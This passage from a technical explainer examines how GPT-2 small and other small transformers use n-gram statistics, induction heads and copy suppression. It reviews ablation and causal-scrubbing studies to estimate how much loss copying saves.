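| Layer of Pythia 1.4B | Ordinary SAE | SAE with token table | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
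| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The token table helps at every depth, but it prevents a smaller share of the damage in later layers. This is consistent with later vectors depending more on context, although Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs only briefly. The percentages don't measure how well a token table would predict text by itself.

They also compared GPT-2 small's vectors with the vectors it produces when given only the last few tokens. With three tokens, the two sets pointed in similar directions throughout the network. This is the most direct support for an n-gram account of the model's internal state, but similar directions don't guarantee similar predictions, because a small difference can change which token is ranked highest. Running the remaining layers on the vectors from the shortened context and measuring the loss would show how much the difference affects the predictions.

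### When the same tokens lead to different predictions

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested how far simple rules can describe what GPT-2 small's attention heads do. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each head and looked for pairs of inputs that activate its features. For example, one first-layer feature activates at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. They call this a skip-gram rule because any number of tokens can come between the two.

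About 100 such rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, and the fit was best in the early layers. The test was fairly lenient, because the rules only had to predict whether a feature was active, and the comparison was between the strongest activations and randomly chosen inactive cases. Few of those inactive cases would have resembled the pattern closely enough to trigger a rule by mistake.

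Many features also had exceptions. One first-layer feature activates at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" has appeared. That token draws the head's attention away from "://", which suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues found possible exceptions of this kind for over a quarter of first-layer features, and for more in later layers. When they inserted the interfering token into real examples, the features' activations fell, and each extra copy lowered them further.

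Another first-layer feature, in head 10, tends to activate more strongly the more often "games" has appeared. Head 10 is one of the six heads that gather a bag of recent tokens, and a bag contains more copies of a repeated word. A table could reproduce these cases only if its entries also recorded which words had appeared earlier and how often. So even the first layer is more than an n-gram table, though the study doesn't measure how much the exceptions and counts reduce the loss.

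*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of context on loss in Pythia 70M. It studies a neuron that is active on German text. This neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and later neurons that complete particular German trigrams work properly only when it is active. The same few tokens can therefore lead to different predictions depending on the language around them.

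Setting the neuron to its average value on English text raised the loss on German parliamentary debates by more than 10%. It more than doubled the loss on 189 trigrams, but Quirke and colleagues chose those trigrams because the neuron mattered for them, so only the first figure describes ordinary German text. Even that figure may overstate the neuron's contribution, because later layers received the signal for English instead of no signal.

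The study also shows that finding a neuron with a clear meaning is weak evidence that the neuron affects the loss. At some point in training, 229 neurons could accurately distinguish German from English. Removing most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

Pythia 70M learned to predict the selected trigrams early in training, when removing the German neuron still made almost no difference to those predictions. It came to depend on the neuron only gradually, while its loss on the trigrams barely improved. The large rise in loss when the neuron is removed therefore reflects how the finished model makes these predictions, but is a poor measure of how much the model gained by making them depend on context.

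## How induction heads copy, and how well the standard account describes them

Induction heads copy from the model's context, so unlike an n-gram table, they can complete a name that never appeared in the training data. The standard account explains this with two attention heads working in sequence. On a small test model, that account recovered about a third of what the induction heads contribute to the loss, and fuller versions recovered about 90%. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the probability of tokens that other components are about to copy, so the effect of copying depends on which other heads are active.

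### Completing "Dursley" in two steps

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" early on and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". The tokeniser splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the current token is "urs" and the next one is "ley". A bigram table has to spread its prediction over everything that follows "urs" in its corpus. A transformer can use the earlier mention instead:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the previous token was urs". It leaves a similar mark at every other position.
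2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these marks. The mark at "ley" matches, so the head attends to that position and copies the token there. This raises the score for "ley".

Every attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query at the current position $i$, and a key and a value at each position $j$ that it can attend to. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the calculation is

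$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_j=W_Kx_j,\qquad v_j=W_Vx_j$$

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j),\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j$$

where $x$ is the stream's vector, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the stream. In the example, the query at the second "urs" encodes the current token, "urs". The key at "ley" encodes the token before it, which is also "urs", so the dot product is large. The value at "ley" encodes "ley" itself. Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick, because a head that matches "urs" with "urs" then attends to the token after it.

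As an example with invented numbers, suppose the matching position has an attention score of 6 and 40 other positions have a score of 0. Softmax gives the match e⁶/(e⁶ + 40), or 91% of the attention. If full attention to "ley" would raise its logit by 4, the head raises it by 3.64, which multiplies the odds of "ley" by 38. If its bigram probability were 2%, its probability would rise to 44% and its surprisal would fall from 3.91 nats to 0.83.

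The two heads have to be in different layers because the key at "ley" must already contain information about "urs". Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for cases where one head's output helps form another head's keys. In the two-layer model they studied, which has no MLP layers, a single first-layer head supplied this information to all the induction heads. When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to the first position in the text. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

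A one-layer model can also copy, but more crudely. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copy. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their probability. If " Ralph" appeared earlier, for instance, the head can complete a later "R" with "alph". This copying depends on learned statistics about which tokens go together, whereas the induction rule works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

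GPT-2 small could also find the right position by having an earlier head attend from the second "urs" to the first and copy the first one's position vector. The induction head could then use that vector to attend to the next position. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 small has and many newer models lack.

### The copying heads in GPT-2 small

Random tokens are also the standard test for induction heads, because n-gram statistics don't help predict them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's score (copying). Real heads have these properties to varying degrees, so whether a head counts as an induction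 head depends on the cut-off.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small for previous-token heads and induction heads. They drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence once, and measured two averages for each of the 144 heads. The first was the attention from each token to the previous token, which is high for previous-token heads. The second was the attention from each token in the second half to the token after its first occurrence, 99 positions back, which is high for induction heads.

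The table uses the common notation in which 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

| Heads | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads | The two highest previous-token scores on repeated random tokens (Wang and colleagues) |
| 5.1 | Induction, mainly where at least two tokens match | Inspection of its top sparse autoencoder features (Kissane and colleagues) |
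| 5.5 | Induction, mainly on shorter matches | The same inspection |
| 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" induction | Attention patterns on sentences with a repeated name (Wang and colleagues) |

The difference between 5.1 and 5.5 may help explain why a model has several heads that seem to do the same thing. In "Mrs. Durs", both " D" and "urs" match the earlier mention, which is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. Kissane and colleagues base the distinction on the ten features most closely tied to each head, so it describes what each head mostly does and does not rule out other functions. The fuzzy heads are weaker cases, since head 5.8 gives the expected token less than a tenth of its attention and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the repeated name.

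Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that should end in one of two names. In one example, after Mary and John went to the store, "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They traced this answer to a circuit of 26 heads. Two induction heads in this circuit also showed prefix matching and copying on the random sequences, but in these sentences they help signal that "John" has appeared twice, so that later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads then copy "Mary" into the prediction without using induction, which would predict "the", the word that followed the earlier "to".

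Ablating the induction heads measures all their effects on predictions, which can include effects other than copying the next token. It leaves in place the name movers, which can copy the next token without induction.

The same study supports the two-step account in GPT-2 small, at least for these sentences. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects on the answer through the induction heads' keys, as the account predicts. The route using position vectors would need heads that act through the queries, but Wang and colleagues looked for these and found no significant effect.

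In GPT-2 small, induction heads probably match and copy the first MLP layer's transformed version of a token's embedding, rather than the embedding itself, as the standard account has it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer, and the loss on 3,000 OpenWebText documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. Later layers evidently don't need the original embedding.

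Induction in larger models may be more abstract. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some heads match tokens that are similar rather than identical, such as the same word in two languages, and copy a similar continuation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts in three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also finds a few heads in each model that seem to do both. Neither result gives a figure for GPT-2 small.

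### What the two-step account leaves out

The most detailed test of the account used a smaller model. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs on OpenWebText. The researchers used attention patterns to identify a previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

Their method, causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis by replacing the inputs that shouldn't matter if it is true. For example, if an induction head's value at each position depends only on the token there, then replacing every other input to the value with its counterpart from an unrelated text should leave the loss unchanged. Any rise in loss comes from replacing information that does matter.

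They tested only predictions where induction is likely to be useful. To choose them, they adjusted a bigram table with a simple copying rule:

$$\ln\frac{P(B)}{1-P(B)}=\ln\frac{P_2(B)}{1-P_2(B)}+\beta(m-n)$$

Here $P_2(B)$ is the bigram probability of token $B$ after the current token $A$, $m$ is the number of times $B$ has followed $A$ in the text so far, and $n$ is the number of times another token has. $\beta$ sets how strongly these occurrences count. With $\beta$ = 3 (an invented value), one earlier "ursley" would raise a 2% probability for "ley" to 29%, while one earlier "urs" followed by a different token would instead lower it to 0.1%.

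The researchers listed each token after which this rule beat the bigram table by a set margin on average. They then tested every prediction made directly after a listed token, including those where copying would give the wrong answer.

The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the researchers gave the two induction heads an unrelated text and left the rest of the model on the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it closed:

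$$\text{restored}=\frac{0.213-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213-0.160}$$

The textbook account restored 35%, for a loss of about 0.194. The table shows how the score improved as the induction heads were allowed to use more information. The middle columns test the claim about one input at a time.

| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
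| Other first-layer heads, without text-specific attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for matching | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The real attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A simpler rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the last figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the textbook row, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 36%. The account as a whole is therefore poor even though the errors in its separate claims are moderate.

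The first refinement brings the figure to 62% by allowing for the effect of first-layer heads on the current token's vector. Several of these heads attend heavily from each token to itself, which changes the vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have adapted to the changed version. The researchers still took the attention patterns from the unrelated text, so this hypothesis assumes that it doesn't matter how the patterns vary with the text.

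Allowing longer matches raised the figure from 62% to 76%. The queries and keys could now include the last three tokens, so " D" and "urs" could both count towards a match. Head 5.1 in GPT-2 small seems to match tokens this way.

Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. From "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic". With an attention pattern borrowed from another text, these heads attend to the wrong positions. The next step restored the real patterns of these three heads and of the previous-token head. This brought the score to 91%, but made the hypothesis vaguer, since it now allowed for anything those four heads might do.

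The researchers then made the account more specific again. All copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" in the first layer has the same effect as attending to the current one. They therefore replaced the three heads in the queries with versions that always attend to their own position, and went back to the earlier treatment of the keys. This account restored 86%.

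A last variant accounted for the previous-token head behaving differently after "a" or "an", after curly quotation marks (which the tokeniser splits in two), and at "to" or a full stop. Distinguishing these positions from all others raised the score to 89%, the figure in the introduction to Redwood's write-up. The 86%, 89% and 91% scores are for different hypotheses about the same heads.

These percentages are not shares of the model's loss, because even the 0% baseline keeps the rest of the model running normally, including any bigram predictions and all the other second-layer heads. A score of 100% would mean that the hypothesis includes all the information the two induction heads need to achieve their usual average loss. It would not mean that induction explains all of the model's predictions, or even that these heads do only induction.

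The absolute losses are also hard to interpret. A loss of 0.160 nats per token would mean that the model gives the correct token a probability of 85% on average, which is implausible for a two-layer model when GPT-2 small's average on OpenWebText is below 5%. This could be because the reported loss is averaged over all positions, with the unselected ones counted as zero. That would not affect the percentages, but it means that 0.053 nats may not be the reduction in loss per selected token.

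### A stricter test on all tokens

Redwood's scores compare only average losses, so errors in opposite directions on different tokens cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoided this by averaging the size of the error on each token:

$$\text{explained}=1-\frac{\text{average of }|L_{\text{hypothesis}}-L_{\text{model}}|}{\text{average of }|L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}|}$$

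They tested apparently the same two-layer model, also at Redwood, on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 OpenWebText documents. This time they included every token, whether or not induction was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads a different text changed the loss by an average of 0.702 nats per token, counting rises and falls alike.

The textbook account explained 28.2% of this effect. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to nearby positions raised the figure to 48.6%, and also allowing for longer matches raised it to 55.2%. These figures are well below Redwood's earlier ones for similar refinements, but the two tests used different tokens and different measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

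Much of the remainder came from one of the induction heads, which also does what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Some tokens, especially names, tend to recur once they have appeared, and the head raises their probability whether or not the current token has occurred before. Adding parroting to the hypothesis brought the figure to 73.5%, which still left over a quarter of the effect unexplained, even though the model has only two layers and no MLPs.

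In another of their examples, induction makes the prediction worse. An article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the model predicts "Folk". The version with impaired induction heads gives "Jazz" a higher probability.

### Copy suppression

GPT-2 small can reduce mistaken copying through what McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. They found that head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

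Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "love" 60% and "war" 20% before the head acts, and that the head lowers the score of "love" by 2. The probability of "love" falls to 17% and that of "war" rises to 42%. Surprisal is then 0.73 nats lower than before if "war" comes next, and 1.27 nats higher if "love" does. In this example the head reduces the average loss if "love" comes next less than about 37% of the time, so it helps when the rest of the model gives the copied token too much probability.

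McDougall and colleagues found evidence for both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights:

- When the model is predicting a given token, the head's attention score is highest for that same token. This holds for 95.7% of the vocabulary.
- When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. This holds for 84.7% of the vocabulary, and for 78% of the cases in OpenWebText where the head attends strongly to something.

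Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The head often makes related tokens less likely too, so "prisons" earlier in a text can reduce the probability of "prison".

To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the score of the token it came from. They then compared the effect on the model's predictions with that of replacing the head's direct output by its average:

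$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline D_{\text{average output}}}$$

$\overline D$ is the average KL divergence, $\sum_t p_t\ln(p_t/q_t)$, of the altered predictions $q$ from the model's normal predictions $p$. It is zero if the two are identical. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

The figure depends on the measure, as it did for induction. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens can't cancel out. McDougall and colleagues also used the head's actual attention weights to get the 76.9%. When they calculated the attention only from the tokens the model was predicting, the figure was 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The evidence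 that copy suppression is the head's main role is convincing, but the account doesn't fully predict when the head will act or how strongly.

The head's net effect on the loss is small. McDougall and colleagues chart how the loss changes when they remove the head's effects along different paths, and the chart's whole scale covers 0.014 nats, although a footnote puts the direct effect above 0.05. The head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on. Half of its benefit comes from the 5% of predictions it affects most, and 80% of a sample of those predictions showed all the steps of copy suppression.

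Researchers identify induction heads by testing the model on repeated random tokens. In this test, head 10.7 counteracts induction more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. It suppresses the repeated token, which only makes predictions worse because that token is always correct.

Copying is difficult to measure by ablation because other heads can compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Some of the compensating heads were backup heads that started copying the name. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, compensated by suppressing the name less, since there was less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

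An invented example shows why the effects don't add up. Suppose a copying head raises a token's score by 3 and a suppressing head responds by lowering it by 1, so together they raise it by 2.

| Heads removed | Token's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| Copying head | 0 | −2 |
| Suppressing head | 3 | +1 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

The separate changes add up to −1, but removing both heads changes the score by −2. The copying head adds 2 points when the suppressing head is active and 3 when it isn't. Similarly, the increase in GPT-2 small's loss, in nats, when its induction heads are removed measures what they contribute after the rest of the model has adjusted. A bigram table would not adjust in this way to an added copying rule.

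## How much loss copying saves on ordinary text

Copying probably saves a model like GPT-2 small a few tenths of a nat per token when it has several hundred tokens of context. The best evidence is a sudden improvement early in the training of other models. Researchers have also disabled GPT-2 small's induction heads, but they measured repetition, accuracy on small tasks, or the difference between early and late tokens, none of which tells us how much the model's average loss rises.

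### How often copying helps, and by how much

In its simplest form, the saving is a product:

$$\text{saving per token}=f\times s$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of tokens that copying can predict, and $s$ is the average reduction in surprisal on those tokens, beyond the reduction from counts. With invented values of $f$ = 30% and $s$ = 0.5 nats, copying reduces the loss by an average of 0.15 nats per token over the whole text.

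Copying also makes some predictions worse, so the full sum has a second term:

$$\text{saving per token}=f\times s-g\times c$$

where $g$ is the fraction of tokens at which copying promotes the wrong token and $c$ is the average cost. If copying adds 0.05 nats to the surprisal of another 30% of tokens, the saving falls from 0.15 to 0.135 nats.

A wrong copy usually raises the loss by less than a correct copy lowers it. In the earlier example of "Mrs. Durs", copying raised the probability of "ley" from 2% to 44%, which lowered the loss by 3.08 nats. If a different token had come next, the loss would have been 0.55 nats higher than without copying, because "ley" took probability from the other tokens. Copying this strongly therefore reduces the average loss as long as it is right more than about 15% of the time.

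Copying saves much less on tokens that counts already predict well. If counts give "the" a probability of 25% after "of", and copying from an earlier "of the" raises it to 30%, the loss on that token falls by only 0.18 nats.

### Almost a third of tokens complete a repeated pair

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measured how often text gives a model something to copy. They counted a token $x_j$ as copyable if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the same context:

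$$(x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\quad\text{for some } i<j$$

They applied this test to 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, and 13.2 billion of them, or 31.7%, were copyable.

This figure overstates the importance of copying. In the 13-token corpus "the cat sat on the mat . the cat ate the fish .", for example, the only copyable token is the second "cat". A bigram table already gives "cat" a probability of 50% after "the", so copying can't improve this prediction by more than 0.69 nats. At three other positions, the current token has appeared before, but the next token has not followed it before. An induction head could promote the wrong token at all three, and the count doesn't include these errors.

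The count also includes tokens that would be hard to copy in practice. If "the" has appeared 20 times in a document with 20 different words after it, any of those words counts as copyable when it follows "the" again, even though an induction head would have to predict which of the 20 comes next.

The loss that copying saves therefore depends on which tokens make up the 31.7%. Suppose copying each copyable token saves either 0.18 nats, as with "the" after "of", or 3.08 nats, as with "ley" after "urs". Before subtracting the loss that wrong copies add, copying saves 0.10 nats per token over the whole text if 5% of the copyable tokens are like "ley", and 0.24 nats if 20% are.

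The fraction would probably be lower for GPT-2 small on web pages. Şahin and colleagues used contexts of 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2 small's maximum, and a longer context contains more earlier pairs. The Pile also includes a lot of computer code, which often repeats phrases such as "public static void".

However, an exact match is a narrow definition of copying. "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens, but their embeddings are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the model that the researchers trained. When they counted any two tokens with a similarity above 0.3 as a match, just over half of all tokens were copyable. They deliberately set this threshold too low, so that share is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

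### Training a model to ignore repeated pairs

The count was mainly for an experiment called HAPAX, named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Şahin and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on the Pile, using the same design as Pythia. The HAPAX model received every token as input, but the training loss left out its predictions of copyable tokens, so training did not reward copying them.

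Leaving out almost a third of the predictions could harm a model whether or not they involve copying, so the researchers trained a comparison model with the same number left out at random. The table shows the results after 5,000 training steps. The last column shows how often each model correctly continued a repeated sequence of random tokens.

| Predictions left out of the training loss | Loss on validation text (nats) | Accuracy on repeated random tokens |
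|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| 31.7%, chosen at random | 2.70 | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens | 3.76 | 13.3% |

The HAPAX model's loss was 1.06 nats higher than that of the model with random omissions. If the whole difference came from copyable tokens, it would be about 3.3 nats per copyable token.

That is far more than copying saves. HAPAX training counted only predictions where the correct next token had not already followed the current one. The model could therefore reduce its training loss by giving a probability near zero to every token that had already done so. That strategy works very badly on ordinary text, where one of those tokens is correct almost a third of the time.

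The model seems to have learned to avoid repetition. Its accuracy on repeated passages from Wikipedia rose early in training and then declined. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token that induction would copy, six lowered that token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

This habit also damages predictions that don't depend on induction. Once "of the" has appeared in a context, HAPAX training never rewards the model for predicting "the" after "of" there again, although a bigram table would still predict it. Some of the 1.06 nats therefore comes from lost bigram prediction. A model that couldn't copy but hadn't learned to avoid repeated pairs would probably have a lower loss, so 1.06 nats is more useful as an upper limit on what copying saves than as an estimate.

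### The gain between the 50th and the 500th token

A copying mechanism has more to work with later in a text. Olsson and colleagues used this to track copying during training, by comparing the average loss on the 50th token of a context with the average loss on the 500th:

$$D=L_{50}-L_{500}$$

They reverse the sign of this difference and call the result the in-context learning score. The language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, so the score excludes most of the benefit of recognising them.

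They calculated $D$ throughout the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, $D$ started below 0.15 nats. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, never had this rise.

The final value was roughly the same in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. GPT-2 small was not among these models, but its layers have 85 million parameters, which places it between the models with 42 million and 200 million. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a context and then improved at about the same rate as the smaller ones.

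Olsson and colleagues used the opening of a Harry Potter book to see which predictions changed during the abrupt rise. The models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". In the sum, the second change counts as loss added by copying.

The difference $D$ leaves out some of the saving from copying, because copying already helps at the 50th token. Suppose that 10% of tokens are copyable at the 50th position and 40% at the 500th, and that copying saves 0.8 nats on each. Copying then lowers the loss by 0.08 nats at the 50th position and 0.32 nats at the 500th, and $D$ includes only the 0.24 nats between them. A longer context can also help in other ways, such as by clarifying the topic, and $D$ includes those gains too.

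HAPAX helps separate copying from the other gains. Şahin and colleagues repeated the calculation using only cases where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. In these cases, the ordinary model's gain did not rise abruptly and was not statistically different from the HAPAX model's. Context still helped, but its benefit grew gradually. The abrupt part of the gain in ordinary training is therefore probably due to copying.

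Across all tokens, the HAPAX model's gain worsened during training. This makes sense if the model had learned to avoid repeated pairs, because there are more of them to avoid by the 500th token.

The abrupt rise from below 0.15 to about 0.4 nats is a gain of at least 0.25 nats. Olsson and colleagues estimate that it makes up over 75% of the final gain, or about 0.3 nats. This is the best available estimate of how much loss copying saves between the 50th and 500th tokens, though it comes from models trained on different data from GPT-2 small.

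On the Pile, a bigram table's loss is about 2.3 nats lower than a unigram table's, and GPT-2 small's is about 4.4 to 5.0 nats lower. Copying's saving of 0.25 to 0.3 nats is a little over a tenth of the bigram table's improvement and 5% to 7% of GPT-2 small's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages copying, because its saving comes on top of everything else the model can do, while the bigram table starts from word frequencies alone.

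### Whether induction heads cause the gain

The abrupt rise in $D$ and the formation of induction heads could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that, when both happen, the model might be learning to use the output of one attention head in another. This would make induction possible, along with other mechanisms that need two heads in sequence.

They tested this by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

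$$k_j' = \alpha k_j+(1-\alpha)k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the previous-token information that normally comes from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change did show the abrupt rise, and in models with two or more layers it came earlier than usual. The experiment makes a common cause less likely in small models, but larger models could have additional mechanisms.

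Their direct evidence comes from ablations, in which they removed attention heads from small models one at a time and recorded how much $D$ changed. In models without MLP layers, almost all of the gain appeared to come from induction heads. The results for models with MLPs were less clear, and one induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite effect from the others. They did not run ablations on their larger models.

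Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence as follows. The small models have up to six layers.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some of the gain | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and knowledge of the mechanism |
| They produce most of the gain | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

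With 12 layers and MLPs, GPT-2 small is outside the range where they have causal evidence.

### Ablations that include GPT-2 small

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated induction heads in GPT-2 small, the three larger GPT-2 models, seven Pythia models and Llama 2 7B. They ranked the heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, then removed the top 1% to 20% of all heads, which in GPT-2 small is one to 29 of its 144 heads. They measured $D$ on 10,000 texts from the Pile.

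In the smallest models, including GPT-2 small, removing induction heads did not change $D$ significantly more than removing random heads, but it had a clear effect in models with at least 345 million parameters. Taken at face value, this suggests that induction heads hardly matter in GPT-2 small, which would be surprising given how well they copy random sequences.

However, $D$ is a poor guide to the total damage, as these invented losses show.

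| | Loss on the 50th token | Loss on the 500th token | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| After an ablation that mainly harms late tokens | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| After an ablation that harms both equally | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The second ablation raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both positions, and $D$ stays the same. If GPT-2 small's induction heads reduce the loss nearly as much at the 50th token as at the 500th, removing them could raise the loss a lot without changing $D$ much.

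The comparison with random heads is also hard to interpret in a small model. A random 20% of GPT-2 small's heads includes two or three from the first layer on average, and removing those can disrupt every later layer. If removing random heads reduces $D$ a lot, removing induction heads could reduce it just as much, and the comparison would show no difference.

Yin and Steinhardt may also have left some copying in place when they removed induction heads. To separate these from "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task when a prompt contains worked examples, they kept the 2% of heads that did this most strongly, about three in GPT-2 small. In most of their models, the heads they kept also scored higher on the induction test than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

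This design suits their main question, which was how models learn tasks from examples. They found that removing function vector heads hurt accuracy on such tasks more than removing induction heads did, while in models of 345 million parameters and above, removing induction heads had more effect on $D$. Measuring accuracy on a task with examples therefore can't replace measuring loss on ordinary text.

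An independent researcher disabled induction heads in GPT-2 small and counted repeated tokens in the text it generated. Disabling the six strongest induction heads made the text considerably more repetitive, while disabling other heads chosen at random had almost no effect. For most heads, disabling one alone made no significant difference. Repetition peaked when the top four induction heads were disabled and declined as more were added, perhaps because further damage made the output too random to repeat itself.

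Removing copying heads makes a model repeat itself more, while the HAPAX model repeated itself less than an ordinary one. The results may differ because HAPAX training taught a model to avoid repetition, whereas ablation removes part of a model that learned to work with induction heads. Both interventions change more than the model's ability to copy.

Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor the repetition experiment reports GPT-2 small's average loss with its induction heads disabled. A useful measurement would record the surprisal of every token in a sample of OpenWebText before and after the ablation, then average the changes separately for copyable tokens, for cases where the current token appeared earlier with a different continuation, and for all other tokens. The first two averages would supply the saved and added loss in the sum, and the third would show how much of the damage is unrelated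 to copying.

### How compensation and the type of ablation change the result

Even that measurement would depend on how many heads the researcher removed at once. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two induction heads each raise a token's score by 3, and the token would have a probability of 2% without them. The last row adds a backup head that raises the score by 2 but becomes active only when both induction heads are removed.

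| Heads removed | Probability of the token | Surprisal (nats) | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.11 | – |
| Either one | 29% | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Both, with no backup head | 2% | 3.91 | 3.80 |
| Both, with a backup head | 13% | 2.03 | 1.92 |

Removing either head alone raises the surprisal by 1.12 nats, for a total of 2.24, but removing both raises it by 3.80. The combined effect is larger than the sum even without a backup head, because once one head has made the token likely, the other has less left to improve. Olsson and colleagues warn that the layer normalisation before the final scores can also hide the importance of heads that do similar work. Testing heads one at a time, as they did, can therefore underestimate what the heads save together.

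A backup head reduces the measured effect further, roughly halving the damage in the table from 3.80 to 1.92 nats. The lower figure underestimates how much copying saves, because the backup head also copies. Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small among the heads that copy names.

The replacement for a head's output can push the result the other way:

- Setting the output to zero removes whatever the head adds on every text, and later layers may rely on that constant part. This can raise the loss for reasons unrelated to copying.
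- Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part, but the average has to come from suitable text. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over prompts with worked examples, then measured $D$ on ordinary documents from the Pile. They repeated their experiments with other types of ablation, but only for accuracy on tasks.
- Using the output from another text keeps its size and form realistic. However, an induction head may then promote a token that it copied from the other text, which does more harm than not copying at all.

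The result of an ablation also depends on which text positions are ablated. When Şahin and colleagues measured how much individual heads contributed to copying, they replaced each head's output only at the position where the model predicts the next token. Replacing a previous-token head's output at every position would also have stopped the copying, and they would have wrongly counted that head as an induction head.

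Models can also compensate during training. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the training loss for the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The penalty weakened the pattern, but the model still copied by attending to a neighbouring position that held the same information. They also tried resetting a head's weights to random values whenever it began to look like an induction head. The 160-million-parameter model in this test ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained normally.

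## Counts and copying together, and the loss they leave

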